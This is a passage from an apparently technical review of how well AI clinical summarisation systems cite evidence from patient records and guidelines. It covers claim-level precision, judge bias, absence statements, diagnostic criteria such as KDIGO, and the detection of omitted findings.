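Here, a system is a model plus the agent software that gives it tools and instructions and runs its tool calls. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models each ran in their maker's own software, and six open-weight models all ran in opencode, an independent program.

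| Agent software | Models | Identifier precision | Claim-level precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | 5 from OpenAI | 0.997–1.000 | 0.961–0.971 |
| opencode | 6 open-weight | 0.989–0.997 | 0.908–0.940 |
| Gemini CLI | 3 from Google | 0.995–0.999 | 0.893–0.903 |
| Claude Code | 2 from Anthropic | 0.985–0.988 | 0.869–0.884 |

The identifier scores are weak evidence of how often a model would choose the wrong ID from a list of several thousand events. The identifiers in this test refer to patients, admissions, intensive-care stays and notes, not single results or doses. A report about one patient needs only a few of them, and the system has just seen them in its tool results. An identifier would also pass if the system cited the right admission for a dose of vancomycin that the patient never received.

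Claim-level precision is more informative. GPT-5.5, acting as judge, split each report into small claims, such as a laboratory value, a dose, an order of events or the absence of a finding, and compared each claim with its cited evidence. A claim counted as supported only if the evidence established it for the right patient and encounter, at a consistent time.

The judge sorted the remaining claims into contradicted and unverifiable, and the unverifiable ones were three to five times as common. Chatrath and colleagues conclude that systems usually go beyond their evidence and seldom misread it. This is plausible and fits the way GPT-4 added follow-up advice to emergency summaries. But "unverifiable" also includes any claim without a usable citation, so it covers true statements with missing references as well as inventions. The logs prepared for judging also cut each tool result at 12,000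 characters, and if the cut applied to the cited evidence too, the judge may have missed some real support.

#### How far to trust the judge

GPT-5.5 was also one of the 16 systems, so it graded its own reports. It ranked fourth of the five OpenAI models on claim-level precision, which is some evidence that it didn't inflate its own scores. However, all five OpenAI models scored above every other model, and a judge might give higher scores to the way its own maker's models write and cite. When GPT-5.5 graded the same reports again, scores changed by at most 0.02. The results are therefore repeatable, but this doesn't rule out a consistent bias. Chatrath and colleagues say the direct test would be to repeat the grading with an independent judge, which they leave for later work.

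Small judging errors also matter more when precision is high. Masimov and colleagues' verifier wrongly flagged at most about 2% of correct claims. If GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 2% of supported claims, those errors would account for about half of the apparent failures in a system that scored 0.96.

#### Supported claims and correct verdicts

A report can cite its facts properly and still reach the wrong conclusion. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 both had a claim-level precision of 0.964, but GPT-5.4-mini got 66.4% of verdicts right and GPT-5.5 got 76.1%. Across the 16 systems, higher precision was not associated with higher verdict accuracy, and the more precise systems showed a slight tendency to miss more of the required findings.

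Some correct verdicts also rested on poor evidence. Clinicians had listed prohibited shortcuts for each question, such as treating the time of an order as the time of the procedure. When Chatrath and colleagues stopped crediting correct verdicts that involved a shortcut, accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points, depending on the system.

Support was much weaker when the same reports cited policies and guidelines. Systems cited these by document and line number, and 95.4% to 100% of the references led to real lines, but the lines supported the attached claim only 46.7% to 81.4% of the time. Those figures may be somewhat low, because the judges sometimes gave too little credit to citations that nearly repeated the source, but the gap is still large. A claim about what a guideline requires may depend on a threshold, an exception and a definition on different pages, whereas a creatinine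 result either matches a claim or doesn't.

### Unsupported claims in a single report

A precision of 0.96 sounds close to perfect, and 0.88 doesn't sound much worse. For a report with 40 claims, the difference is considerable:

| Claim-level precision | Unsupported claims expected | Contradicted claims among them | Chance of no unsupported claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.96 | 1.6 | 0.3–0.4 | 20% |
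| 0.88 | 4.8 | 0.8–1.2 | Under 1% |

The third column is based on the ratio of three to five unverifiable claims for each contradicted one. The last column assumes that errors are independent (0.96⁴⁰ and 0.88⁴⁰). If errors cluster, more reports would have none, but a doctor who reads a 40-claim report should still expect at least one claim that its citation doesn't support.

On a 40-claim report at 0.88, the example checker from the previous section would flag about six claims, four of them correctly. At 0.96, it would flag about three, and more than half of those would be false alarms.

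### Quotations that support only part of a claim

A reader has to look up an event ID elsewhere in the record, but a quotation can save that step if it contains everything needed to verify the claim. Zhang and colleagues tested how well models provide such quotations, using four American guidelines on blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. The test used no patient records.

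GPT-4o-mini wrote 222 questions from 74 subsections of the guidelines. Some were factual, some described a patient, and some were about how to discuss a treatment with a patient. One of the 14 models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, selected the guideline sections in advance, and all 14 received the same ones. The prompt called for two or three sentences, with each claim followed by a marker that contained the section's ID and a short word-for-word quotation.

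The evaluation then put every sentence that made a clinical claim through a series of checks:

1. Does the sentence have a citation?
2. Does the quotation appear in the cited section, allowing for differences in formatting and for an ellipsis?
3. Do the quotations support at least part of the sentence?
4. Do they support every point in it?

Fixed rules answered the first two questions. DeepSeek V4 Flash judged the last two and saw only the question, the sentence and its quotations. These are the results for eight of the models, as percentages of all their claims:

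| Model | Cited | Quoted word for word | At least partly supported | Fully supported | Fully supported after a search for better quotations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5 | 97.6 | 97.4 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
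| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

The two small models at the bottom often failed to cite or to copy accurately. GPT-4.1-mini's coverage is low partly because the scoring rule credits a citation only to the nearest claim before it, and the model tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer. Its coverage rises from 49.6% to 86.3% if each citation can count for up to five preceding claims, but a reader would then have to work out which quotation belongs to which sentence.

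The other six models had almost no failures before the last check. Claude Opus 5 copied all 1,065 of its quotations correctly, but they fully supported little more than a third of its claims. One answer advised low-dose aspirin in pregnancy from the twelfth week. The quotation supported the drug, the dose and the reason for taking it, but not the week to start.

#### Incomplete evidence and false claims

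An incomplete quotation doesn't make a claim false. To find out how many claims had support elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Flash search the sections that the model had already received for the missing part. For Claude Opus 5, their counts give this breakdown of its 658 claims:

| Result | Claims |
| --- | --- |
| Quotations fully supported the claim | 244 |
| Search found the missing support in the same sections | 316 |
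| Search found no support for an added detail | 29 |
| Claim was stronger, broader or more causal than the quotation | 54 |
| Quotations supported no part of the claim | 2 |
| No word-for-word quotation | 13 |

Nearly half of the claims therefore had adequate evidence in the sources but not in the quotation. The 29 additions with no support found are the most likely to be invented. The 54 in the next row are worrying for a different reason. Some change "should" to "must" or apply advice for people with diabetes to everyone. Across all 14 models, the judge found only two contradictions among 7,049 claims with word-for-word quotations.

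The 85.1% in the last column of the earlier table is probably a little too high. A program confirmed that each passage the search returned was in the guideline, but no second judge checked that the passage supplied the missing support. The search succeeded in 87% to 98% of cases for every model, and a model instructed to find support may return a passage that comes close to supporting the claim but doesn't.

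Two of the researchers tested the main judge by labelling 70 claims without seeing its verdicts. Both agreed with all 30 that it had called fully supported. Of the 30 it had called partly supported, one researcher considered four fully supported and the other five, so the judge may be slightly too strict. If the same proportion held for Claude Opus 5's partly supported claims, its share of fully supported claims would rise from 37.1% to about 46%. Grok 4.3, as an alternative judge, was stricter still, so the exact percentages depend on the judge. Claude Opus 5 remained far below GPT-5.4 under every judge.

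#### What changes the rate

Long claims are harder to support because they contain more details. Just over half of the claims that Claude Opus 5 supplied quotations for had at least 35 words, and the quotations fully supported 28% of these, compared with 59% of claims under 25 words. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 72% and 81%, so length explains only part of the difference between the two models.

The prompt explains some of the remaining failures. It had asked for a short passage, which can leave out a necessary detail. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a passage that supports every point in the claim, Claude Opus 5 rose from 37.1% to 54.0%, GPT-5.4 to 88.2% and GPT-5-mini to 88.6%. Quotations became about 27% longer on average, which adds only a little text to read. Part of Claude Opus 5's gain may be chance, because two repeat runs with the original prompt had given 43.4% and 43.2%.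 The improvement is still large for one changed instruction.

In patient records, incomplete citations are mostly a problem for claims that need more than one event. Each event contains its value, unit and time, so a model can't cite only part of it. But a model might write "Creatinine rose from 0.9 mg/dL on 2 March to 1.4 mg/dL on 5 March (E04)" when E04 contains only the second value. The claim is grounded in the record, but the citation is incomplete, and a support check given only E04 should reject the claim.

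Before changing a claim's wording, software should search the supplied data for the missing evidence. If it finds E01, it can add that event to the citation and check the claim again. This search matters more for notes than for structured results, because the sentence that names a drug may be several lines away from the one that explains why the doctor stopped it.

### Why Claude Opus 5 scored 88% in one study and 37% in the other

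Claude Opus 5 supported 88.4% of its claims in the hospital audits and 37.1% in the guideline test, although the two studies used similar measures. One reason is that the audits divided reports into small claims, while the guideline test scored whole sentences and failed any sentence with an unsupported detail. If each small claim had an independent 88.4% chance of support, a sentence with three of them would pass 69% of the time. The rate would drop to 37% at about eight small claims per sentence, which is more than most sentences contain.

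The other main difference is how much evidence the judge saw. In the guideline test, it saw only the short quotation, whereas a citation in the audits could lead to a whole note or a set of retrieved results. When the guideline search covered everything the model had read, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%, close to the figure from the audits. The match is partly coincidence, since the sources and units differ, but it suggests that narrow citations account for most of the gap. Because broad citations score better but take more work to check, a hospital that compares products by "citation accuracy" should ask how much text each citation covers.

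In the audits, claim-level precision was similar for models that shared the same agent software, even when their accuracy differed considerably. Chatrath and colleagues infer that the software, rather than the model, largely determines whether a reader can trace a claim to its evidence. Their main comparison can't establish this, because Codex ran only OpenAI models and Claude Code ran only Anthropic's. They also ran DeepSeek V4 Pro in three programs, but for that test they report accuracy, investigation quality and cost, not claim-level precision.

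The guideline test, by contrast, suggests that the models themselves differ, perhaps because of how their makers trained them to write and cite. Every model had the same prompt and sources, with no vendor's agent software involved, yet the two larger Claude models scored 36% and 37% while the three GPT-5 models scored 60% to 78%. This test isn't conclusive either, because GLM-5.2 was slightly more precise than DeepSeek V4 Pro in the audits but had half its rate of full support with quotations. Both the model and the software probably matter, so a hospital would have to test the combination it plans to use.

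Many of the tested models already have successors. Zhang and colleagues included Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, which are newer than the Gemini 3.6 Flash and Kimi K2.7 Code in the audits. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released newer models than GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. A newer model doesn't necessarily cite better. GPT-5-mini is older than most of the models in the guideline test and had the best result, while Kimi K3 had one of the worst. Gemini Flash did improve somewhat, from an average of 65.0% over three runs for 3.6 to 70.7% for 3.8.

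### Choosing the right sentences from a note

The ArchEHR-QA contests come closer to ordinary clinical text. They grew out of Soni and Demner-Fushman's dataset of patients' questions, and participants build systems that answer from numbered sentences in hospital notes. *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) describes the first contest, which drew 29 teams and had 20 cases for development and 100 for testing. Answers could be at most 75 words long and had to cite the note sentences that supported them.

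Annotators labelled each note sentence as essential to the answer, supplementary or not relevant. The strict citation score counted only essential sentences as correct, while the lenient score also counted supplementary ones. Half of a system's overall score came from the strict citation score and half from automatic comparisons of the answer's text with a reference.

A sample answer in the overview shows how this works. The patient asks why doctors chose ERCP, a procedure to clear the bile duct, instead of medication. The essential note sentences are 1, 5, 6 and 7, and sentences 2 and 8 are supplementary. The answer cites 1, 3, 7 and 8:

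| Score | Correct citations | Sentences it should cite | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 2 of 4 | 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Lenient | 3 of 4 | 6 | 75% | 50% | 60% |

The organisers call this measure "factuality", but it doesn't test whether a cited sentence supports the claim beside it. The sample answer cites sentence 1 for the claim that medication alone might not clear the blockage, but that sentence describes the placement of stents and doesn't mention medication. The citation still earns full credit because sentence 1 is essential. An example answer on the ArchEHR-QA website contains a clearer error. It attributes a patient's aneurysm to its own rupture, yet cites the right sentence, which is about emergency surgery for a ruptured aneurysm. The rules also allow the scoring to ignore uncited sentences, so an invented one may not lower this half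 of the score.

Team LAMAR had the best strict F1 with the final labels, at 58.8%. About half of the sentences it cited were essential, and it found 72% of all essential sentences. The organisers' baseline, Llama 3.3 70B with a simple prompt, had the highest precision, at 65.3%, but found only 32.8% of the essential sentences. The best teams scored higher than the baseline mostly by citing more sentences.

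These scores can't be compared with the 0.87 to 0.97 from the hospital audits, because a system can support every claim and still score poorly if it cites a supplementary sentence or leaves out an essential one. The annotators also disagreed about some labels. The team ArgHiTZ had the highest strict F1 under the preliminary labels, 60.5%, but the same answers scored 50.1% after the annotators reconciled their disagreements. The organisers also changed the reference text. They first compared answers with the notes and questions, and later with answers written by clinicians. Mainly because of this change, DMIS Lab's text score dropped from 48.8% to 15.4% and the team fell from first place overall to nineteenth.

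The 2026 contest had 167 cases and four separate tasks: rewriting the patient's question, selecting the smallest set of supporting sentences, writing the answer, and matching each sentence of a clinician's answer to its evidence in the note (*Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, 2026). Separating these steps lets a team see whether its system chose poor evidence or used good evidence badly. The first three tasks used 47 new test cases, and the matching task used those and the 100 older ones (*sebis at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, 2026).

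Of the four tasks, matching is the closest to checking whether cited evidence supports a claim. *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026* describes the entry that won the matching task, which relied on prompting and also placed third in writing answers. The team found that, with the right prompt, MedGemma 3 27B, an open model adapted to medicine, was highly competitive with proprietary models. This is encouraging for hospitals that can't send records to an outside company. But the answers in this task came from clinicians who could see the note, so a system mainly has to find evidence that exists, while a checker for model-written text also has to recognise when the record contains none.

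## Calculations, diagnoses and statements that something is absent

A citation rule works best for claims such as "Creatinine was 1.4 mg/dL on 5 March (E04)", where one event supports the whole claim. Doctors also want to know how far the creatinine has risen, whether the rise counts as kidney injury, what caused it and whether the patient got any more vancomycin. No single event is enough to answer any of these questions, and if the patient got no more vancomycin, there may be no event to cite.

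### Calculations

Neither event contains the 0.5 in "Creatinine rose by 0.5 mg/dL (E01, E04)", so the claim also needs its formula. Code can then do the arithmetic:

```
{ "text": "Creatinine rose by {{result}} mg/dL from 2 to 5 March.",
  "events": ["E01", "E04"],
  "formula": "E04.value - E01.value" }
```

The software inserts the result, and a checker can repeat the calculation, but the model can still choose the wrong inputs. If it subtracted E03 instead of E01, the software would correctly compute a rise of 0.3, which is smaller than the rise between the dates in the sentence. The support check therefore only needs to cover whether the inputs and formula are right.

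Models do worse when they must gather several inputs than when they look up one. Du, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, tested 14 models on simulated consultations built from MIMIC-IV records. The models met 82.6% of the grading criteria on English questions that needed one lookup, but 47.5% on questions that needed two or more sources. Some of the harder questions also required an interview with a simulated patient, which models handled badly, so the difficulty of combining record entries doesn't explain the whole gap.

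### Diagnoses and their criteria

Whether a rise of 0.5 mg/dL is an acute kidney injury depends on the definition. The usual definition comes from KDIGO (Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes), an international body that writes kidney guidelines. According to *Guideline on the use of iodinated contrast media*, KDIGO requires a rise of at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, or to at least 1.5 times the baseline within 7 days. Low urine output also counts, but the invented record has no urine data. The guideline also gives an older definition for injury from contrast, a rise of at least 0.5 mg/dL or 25% within 72 hours of receiving the dye.

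Chatrath and colleagues use the same two thresholds in CliniCARE-Bench, but apply both to any creatinine within 48 hours after the scan. The invented patient meets every version, but the versions don't all use the same events:

| Criterion | Events needed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KDIGO, 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours | E03 and E04, 24 hours apart | Rise of 0.3, just met |
| KDIGO, 1.5 times baseline within 7 days | E01 and E04, 70 hours apart | Ratio of 1.56, met |
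| CliniCARE-Bench, within 48 hours after the scan | E01, E02 and E04 | Rise of 0.5 and ratio of 1.56 at 40 hours, met |
| Older contrast definition, within 72 hours | E01, E02 and E04 | Rise of 0.5 (56%) at 40 hours, met |

A checker given only E01 and E04 couldn't confirm that KDIGO's 48-hour criterion was met, because those results are 70 hours apart. The claim must therefore include its criterion as well as its events. Definitions also differ. A creatinine rise from 0.8 to 1.0 mg/dL in two days, or 25%, meets the older definition of contrast-induced kidney injury but not KDIGO's definition.

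The edition of the guideline also matters. KDIGO (2026) released a draft for public review that would be the first major update since 2012. The KDIGO feedback form defines acute kidney injury by abnormalities of kidney function or structure "in the appropriate clinical context", and no fixed rule can check whether the context is appropriate.

Results close to a threshold need careful code. In the binary arithmetic that most programming languages use by default, 1.4 − 1.1 is 0.2999999999999998, so a naive test for 0.3 would fail. Decimal arithmetic avoids this. Rounding also affects the ratio of 1.56. If the laboratory rounded both results to one decimal place, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.42 to 1.71.

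The baseline is a bigger source of uncertainty. Chatrath and colleagues use the lowest creatinine from 3 to 12 months before admission. If there is none, they use the admission value, and if that is also missing, an estimate for patients with documented chronic kidney disease. E01 can be the baseline only if it is the admission value and there is no result from that earlier period. If a clinic had measured 1.2 mg/dL six months before admission, the benchmark's answer would change to no, even though creatinine had still risen by 0.3 mg/dL in a day.

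For the answer to be yes, the patient must also not be on chronic dialysis or have end-stage kidney disease. So even this simple diagnosis depends partly on what is absent from the record.

Ruling out the injury takes more data than finding it. One high creatinine result after the scan is enough to answer "yes", but answering "no" requires at least two results in the 48 hours, because a single result could miss the peak. At noon on 4 March, the invented record had only E03 to compare with E01, and it was 0.2 higher. The right answer was "lack of data" at that point and "yes" by the next morning.

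### Sequence and cause

The events support "acute kidney injury after CT, by the CliniCARE-Bench creatinine criteria (E01, E02, E04)", if the baseline and dialysis conditions hold. They don't support "acute kidney injury caused by contrast". Chatrath and colleagues' grading prohibits shortcuts such as asserting a cause that the record does not support.

Radiologists make the same distinction. *The Pathophysiology and the Management of Radiocontrast-Induced Nephropathy* explains that the American College of Radiology uses "contrast-associated" for any decline in kidney function within 48 hours of the dye, whatever the cause, and "contrast-induced" for injury caused by the dye. Most studies can't distinguish the two, mainly because they lack a suitable control group. A single patient's record has no control group, so it can't show what the creatinine would have been without the scan.

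The invented patient's kidney injury could have other causes. A nurse gave vancomycin, which can harm the kidneys, about four hours before the scan (E06). The fever the next morning (E07) could mean a serious infection, which can also injure the kidneys. The definitions collected in *Contrast-induced acute kidney injury* exclude cases influenced by surgery, drugs that harm the kidneys or other causes, so the vancomycin alone makes that label hard to justify.

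Researchers often attribute kidney injury to contrast by ruling out other causes. *Incidence of contrast-induced acute kidney injury (CI-AKI) in high-risk oncology patients* first identified patients whose creatinine had risen after a scan, then searched their records for sepsis, shock, major surgery, a blocked urinary tract and kidney injury that began before the scan. This is a reasonable way to count cases in a study, but the causal claim depends on all the other causes being absent, and the search would miss any cause that nobody recorded.

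A summary can still report a doctor's opinion about the cause. If a note contains "kidney injury, probably from contrast", the model could write "The doctor thought contrast was the probable cause" and cite that sentence. The note establishes what the doctor thought, which is all the summary claims, but the model has to keep the word "probable".

### Three kinds of absence

An absence statement is a claim that something did not happen or is not in the record. Similar wording can hide quite different claims:

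| Kind of absence | Example | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not recorded | "The record contains no second dose of vancomycin" | A search of the record of given doses |
| Looked for and not found | "The blood culture grew no bacteria" | The culture result, which is an ordinary event |
| Did not occur | "The patient received no second dose" | An entry saying that the nurse withheld the dose, or a search of a source that would contain every dose |

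A statement that something is absent is easiest to support with a negative test, because somebody examined the patient and recorded the result. Without one, it is easy to confuse an event that didn't happen with one that is missing from the record. A dose can be missing because nobody gave it, because the nurse forgot to chart it, or because the software never loaded the table containing it. The statement "received no second dose" is true only if nobody gave the dose.

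The answer to one CliniCARE-Bench question, whether a patient had a CT or MRI during an intensive-care stay, depends on this difference. If there are no imaging orders, the system may answer "no" only when the list of orders for the stay is present and complete. If an order was cancelled and there is no radiology report, the system should answer "lack of data". Another question asks for discrepancies between a patient's home drugs and discharge drugs. If the home list is missing, a program that compares the two lists could report no omissions simply because it had nothing to compare.

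### Citing a search

An absence has no event to cite, but the search that failed to find one can have an ID of its own. Suppose a doctor asks at noon on 5 March whether the invented patient has had more vancomycin. The software could log this search:

```
{ "id": "Q01",
  "patient": "p-204",
  "source": "medication administrations",
  "drug": "vancomycin, all routes",
  "from": "3 March 10:16",
  "to": "5 March 12:00",
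  "source_loaded": true,
  "result_limit_reached": false,
  "results": 0 }
```

The model can now write "Vancomycin was ordered every 12 hours (E05), but the record shows only one dose, at 10:15 on 3 March (E06, Q01)." This is more useful than inventing a second dose or leaving out the discrepancy, because the patient may have missed several doses of an antibiotic.

The log has to record which patient, dates and sources were searched, because a search of the wrong patient or of an unloaded table also returns nothing. A search of medication orders doesn't show whether a dose was given. Du and colleagues' search tools show that most of this information is available when the query runs. Every search requires a patient ID, many can be limited to one admission, and orders and given doses have separate tools. The search for test results also accepts a code, a date range and a maximum number of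 results.

Chatrath and colleagues similarly treat empty results as evidence. Their scoring counts a required source as consulted if the query had the right scope, even when it returned nothing.

A reference check can use fixed rules to test much of an absence statement. It confirms that Q01 exists, concerns this patient, covers the period in the claim, used the right source and returned nothing. It can also rerun the search over a period with a known result. If a vancomycin search of all of 3 March doesn't return E06, the query is broken. Fixed rules are especially valuable here because model judges are better at verifying what is present than what is missing, as the title of *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) suggests.

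Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, give the general rule. Let S(q) be everything the question covers and S(E) everything the evidence covers. If the evidence contains no sign of the thing in question, then

"no" is justified only if E is complete for S(E), and S(q) ⊆ S(E)

The symbol ⊆ means that the evidence covers the question's entire scope. Q01 can support a claim about doses up to noon on 5 March, but not one about the whole admission. A "no" here is also only as reliable as its source. If a nurse gave a dose and never charted it, the administration record isn't complete in the sense the rule requires.

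Min and colleagues tested three small models on 2,500 pairs of artificial questions. Both questions in a pair had the same wording and the same facts, and the evidence never contained the item asked about. In one, the evidence covered everything, so the answer was no. In the other, it was partial or covered too little, so the answer was unknown. None of the questions used patient records. The table gives error rates with a plain prompt, and with one that explained the rule and made "unknown" the default:

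| Model | Wrong "no", plain prompt | Wrong "unknown", plain prompt | Wrong "no", cautious prompt | Wrong "unknown", cautious prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2% | 21.6% | 13.0% | 30.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% | 11.8% | 12.1% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0% | 0.9% | 31.0% | 6.8% |

The cautious prompt mostly replaced one error with the other. An explicit statement of whether a list was complete or partial mattered much more. When the rule was explained and the models reasoned step by step, they got both answers right in 95% to 100% of pairs that included such a statement. When they had to infer completeness from the type of source, they got both right in only 6% to 15% of pairs, mostly because they treated partial lists as complete.

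In another version, the models described the scope of the question and of the evidence before deciding. In 45% to 72% of the wrong outputs, the first error was in the description of the evidence. For patient records, the software should therefore fill in the scope of the evidence from the query it ran and label partial results. Larger models may infer completeness better, but they don't need to if the software supplies this information.

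### Verdicts that the record could not support

Chatrath and colleagues measured how often current systems give an answer when the record doesn't contain one. Their benchmark has two "cannot tell" verdicts. "Lack of data" means necessary evidence is missing, and "medically ambiguous" means the evidence is there but doesn't settle the question, as when a patient on chronic dialysis has a rising creatinine.

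The 16 systems gave a definite yes or no in 21.3% to 55.3% of the cases that called for neither, but withheld a verdict in only 7.3% to 16.5% of the cases that the record settled.

The counts look different because settled cases were far more common. The published percentages imply about 150 unsettled cases and 600 settled ones. By that estimate, GPT-5.5 gave about 58 unwarranted verdicts and withheld about 46 that it could have given. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the lowest rate of unwarranted verdicts, gave about 32 and withheld about 67.

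Gemini 3.1 Pro also consulted the smallest share of the required record sources, 69% compared with 81% to 90% for the other systems. Some of its caution may have come from failing to find evidence that was there. Across the systems, "lack of data" verdicts were correct only 46% to 67% of the time. Requiring a logged search would at least show a doctor where the system had looked.

Repeating the question does not reliably catch these errors. When five systems each judged 148 cases three times, they gave the same wrong verdict all three times in 13.5% to 20.9% of cases. Each system had its lowest rate of consistently correct verdicts in one of the two "cannot tell" categories.

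#### The missing fluid sample

One case shows how a missing test can be mistaken for a negative result. A patient with cirrhosis was in hospital with confusion caused by liver failure and had a moderate amount of fluid in the abdomen. Infection of that fluid (spontaneous bacterial peritonitis) could have triggered the confusion. Doctors test for it by drawing a sample of the fluid with a needle, but none was recorded during the admission. The record could neither confirm nor exclude the infection, so the reference verdict was "lack of data".

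Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite verdict anyway, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%. Seven of them (Claude Sonnet 5, all three Gemini models and three open-weight models) reported that infection had been excluded, although there was no fluid result.

GPT-5.6 Sol was the only system credited with pointing out that a key possibility had never been investigated, but it still answered "no". The three systems that correctly answered "cannot tell" met none of the nine criteria for how they investigated the case. One of them stated 95% confidence and another 0%. This is a single case chosen as an illustration, but it shows why a correct "cannot tell" needs evidence as much as any other answer.

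A citation rule that allows searches to be cited as evidence could have caught the false exclusion. "Infection of the abdominal fluid was excluded" would need to cite a fluid result, and there was none. The supported version is "The record contains no abdominal fluid sample from this admission (Q02), so infection is neither confirmed nor excluded." Q02 would be a search of procedures, laboratory results and notes for the whole admission.

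### Allowing "not found in the record"

If every claim must cite an event and every question must have an answer, the model has no correct way to report that something is absent. The output format should let the model cite a search instead of an event, and should allow "not found in the record" as a complete answer. It should also separate "not found" from "the evidence conflicts", because a doctor may respond to missing data by ordering another test or calling another hospital, whereas conflicting data needs someone to interpret it.

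Instructions can affect how often models use such options. Chatrath and colleagues report that, in an earlier version of their benchmark, clearer guidance on ambiguity roughly tripled the share of ambiguous cases that systems recognised. Overall accuracy stayed flat, though, so better guidance on when to withhold a verdict doesn't necessarily improve accuracy.

Developers should separately test answers that say something is absent, because ordinary benchmarks can miss them. Du and colleagues discarded draft questions when a key search returned nothing, so their results show little about how models report an empty search.

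Answering "not found" too often also causes problems. A doctor who believes a wrong "not found" may repeat a test or overlook a result that is in the record. Once doctors have seen several of these errors, they will search the record themselves each time, so the system saves them no work.

The problem grows as the share of answerable questions rises. Suppose GPT-5.5's error rates from the benchmark held for 1,000 questions. If 200 of them couldn't be answered from the record, the system would say "cannot tell" correctly for about 123 questions and needlessly for about 62, so two-thirds of its "cannot tell" answers would be right. If only 50 couldn't be answered, it would say "cannot tell" correctly for about 31 and needlessly for about 73, so only 30% would be right. To choose a sensible level of caution, a hospital needs to know how often its own doctors ask questions that can't be answered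 from the record.

A summary could also report an unlimited number of absences. The invented patient's record contains no MRI, no dialysis and no surgery, and listing everything else it lacks would make the creatinine result hard to find. Clinicians could choose in advance which absences each type of document should report. For a patient on vancomycin with a rising creatinine, the list might include missed doses, earlier creatinine results and measurements of the drug's level in the blood. The software can run those searches every time, whether or not the model requests them.

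## Omitted facts and errors already in the record

Reference checks and support checks test what the model wrote. They can't detect a fact that it left out, and they accept a false statement if the record contains the same one. Every sentence in a misleading summary may therefore have a correct citation, as in this account of the invented patient:

> Creatinine rose from 0.9 mg/dL on 2 March to 1.4 mg/dL on 5 March (E01, E04). The patient had a contrast CT on 3 March (E02) and received 1 g of vancomycin the same day (E06).

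Both sentences are grounded, but the summary leaves out the temperature of 38.6 °C on 4 March (E07). A doctor who read only the summary might blame the dye or the vancomycin and stop the antibiotic. The fever suggests an infection that may still need treatment and could itself be injuring the kidneys.

Omissions may be more common than hallucinations. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations in 147 summaries (cited in Lin, Welch and colleagues, *OmitEHR*, 2026).

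### Recall of required findings

To measure omissions, someone first has to decide what the text should contain. Given a list of required findings,

recall = required findings that the output reports / all required findings

For the invented patient, a clinician might require a summary to include the creatinine trend, the scan, the vancomycin and the fever. The summary above includes three of the four, so its recall is 75%, although its claim-level precision is 100%.

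Strict citation could lower recall. Suppose a draft reports all ten required findings, but the model finds adequate citations for only eight. Deleting the other two raises citation precision from 80% to 100% but lowers recall from 100% to 80%.

CliniCARE-Bench measures both quantities. Each of its 25 audit questions has 4 to 11 required findings, and a model judge decides whether the report addresses each one, either by presenting the evidence or by stating that it is absent. The 16 systems covered between 60.4% and 84.3% of the required findings. Four of them show how differently the two scores can combine:

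| System | Claim-level precision | Finding coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.884 | 0.843 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.971 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.964 | 0.673 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.903 | 0.604 |

Chatrath and colleagues report a correlation of −0.22 between precision and coverage and describe it as a trade-off, but sixteen systems are too few to establish one. Even if the systems were independent, which they aren't, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.3. The figure also depends heavily on single systems, and would be −0.54 without Gemini 3.1 Pro and −0.08 without Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest precision and above-average coverage, so a system can evidently do fairly well on both.

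A better test would compare the same model with and without a citation rule. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues did this in their obituary experiment, and requiring field references seemed to cause only slightly more omissions.

### Finding omissions without a list

Clinicians can list the required findings for a fixed audit question, but what belongs in a discharge summary depends on the patient. Lin and colleagues' system, OmitEHR, instead learns what matters from summaries that doctors wrote before language models came into wide use. It works in three steps:

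1. GPT-5-mini compared 2.9 million sentences from the notes of 5,000 hospital stays with the account of each stay that a clinician had written. It judged that the account directly included 5.9% of the sentences, was indirectly related to 30.5%, and had no connection to the rest.
2. A much smaller model learned from these labels to predict which sentences a clinician would include or draw on.
3. For a new summary, the small model selects the 100 highest-scoring sentences. A language model checks whether the summary covers each one, and the software lists those that it doesn't.

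To test the results, Lin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 stays. Two clinicians reviewed the top ten candidates per stay from OmitEHR and ten from a system in which GPT-5-mini scored the importance of every sentence. They didn't know which system had produced each candidate.

| | OmitEHR | Scoring by GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates that at least one clinician confirmed | 141 of 250 (56.4%) | 83 of 250 (33.2%) |
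| Candidates that both confirmed | 71 of 250 (28.4%) | 17 of 250 (6.8%) |
| Confirmed omissions per summary (at least one clinician) | 5.64 | 3.32 |
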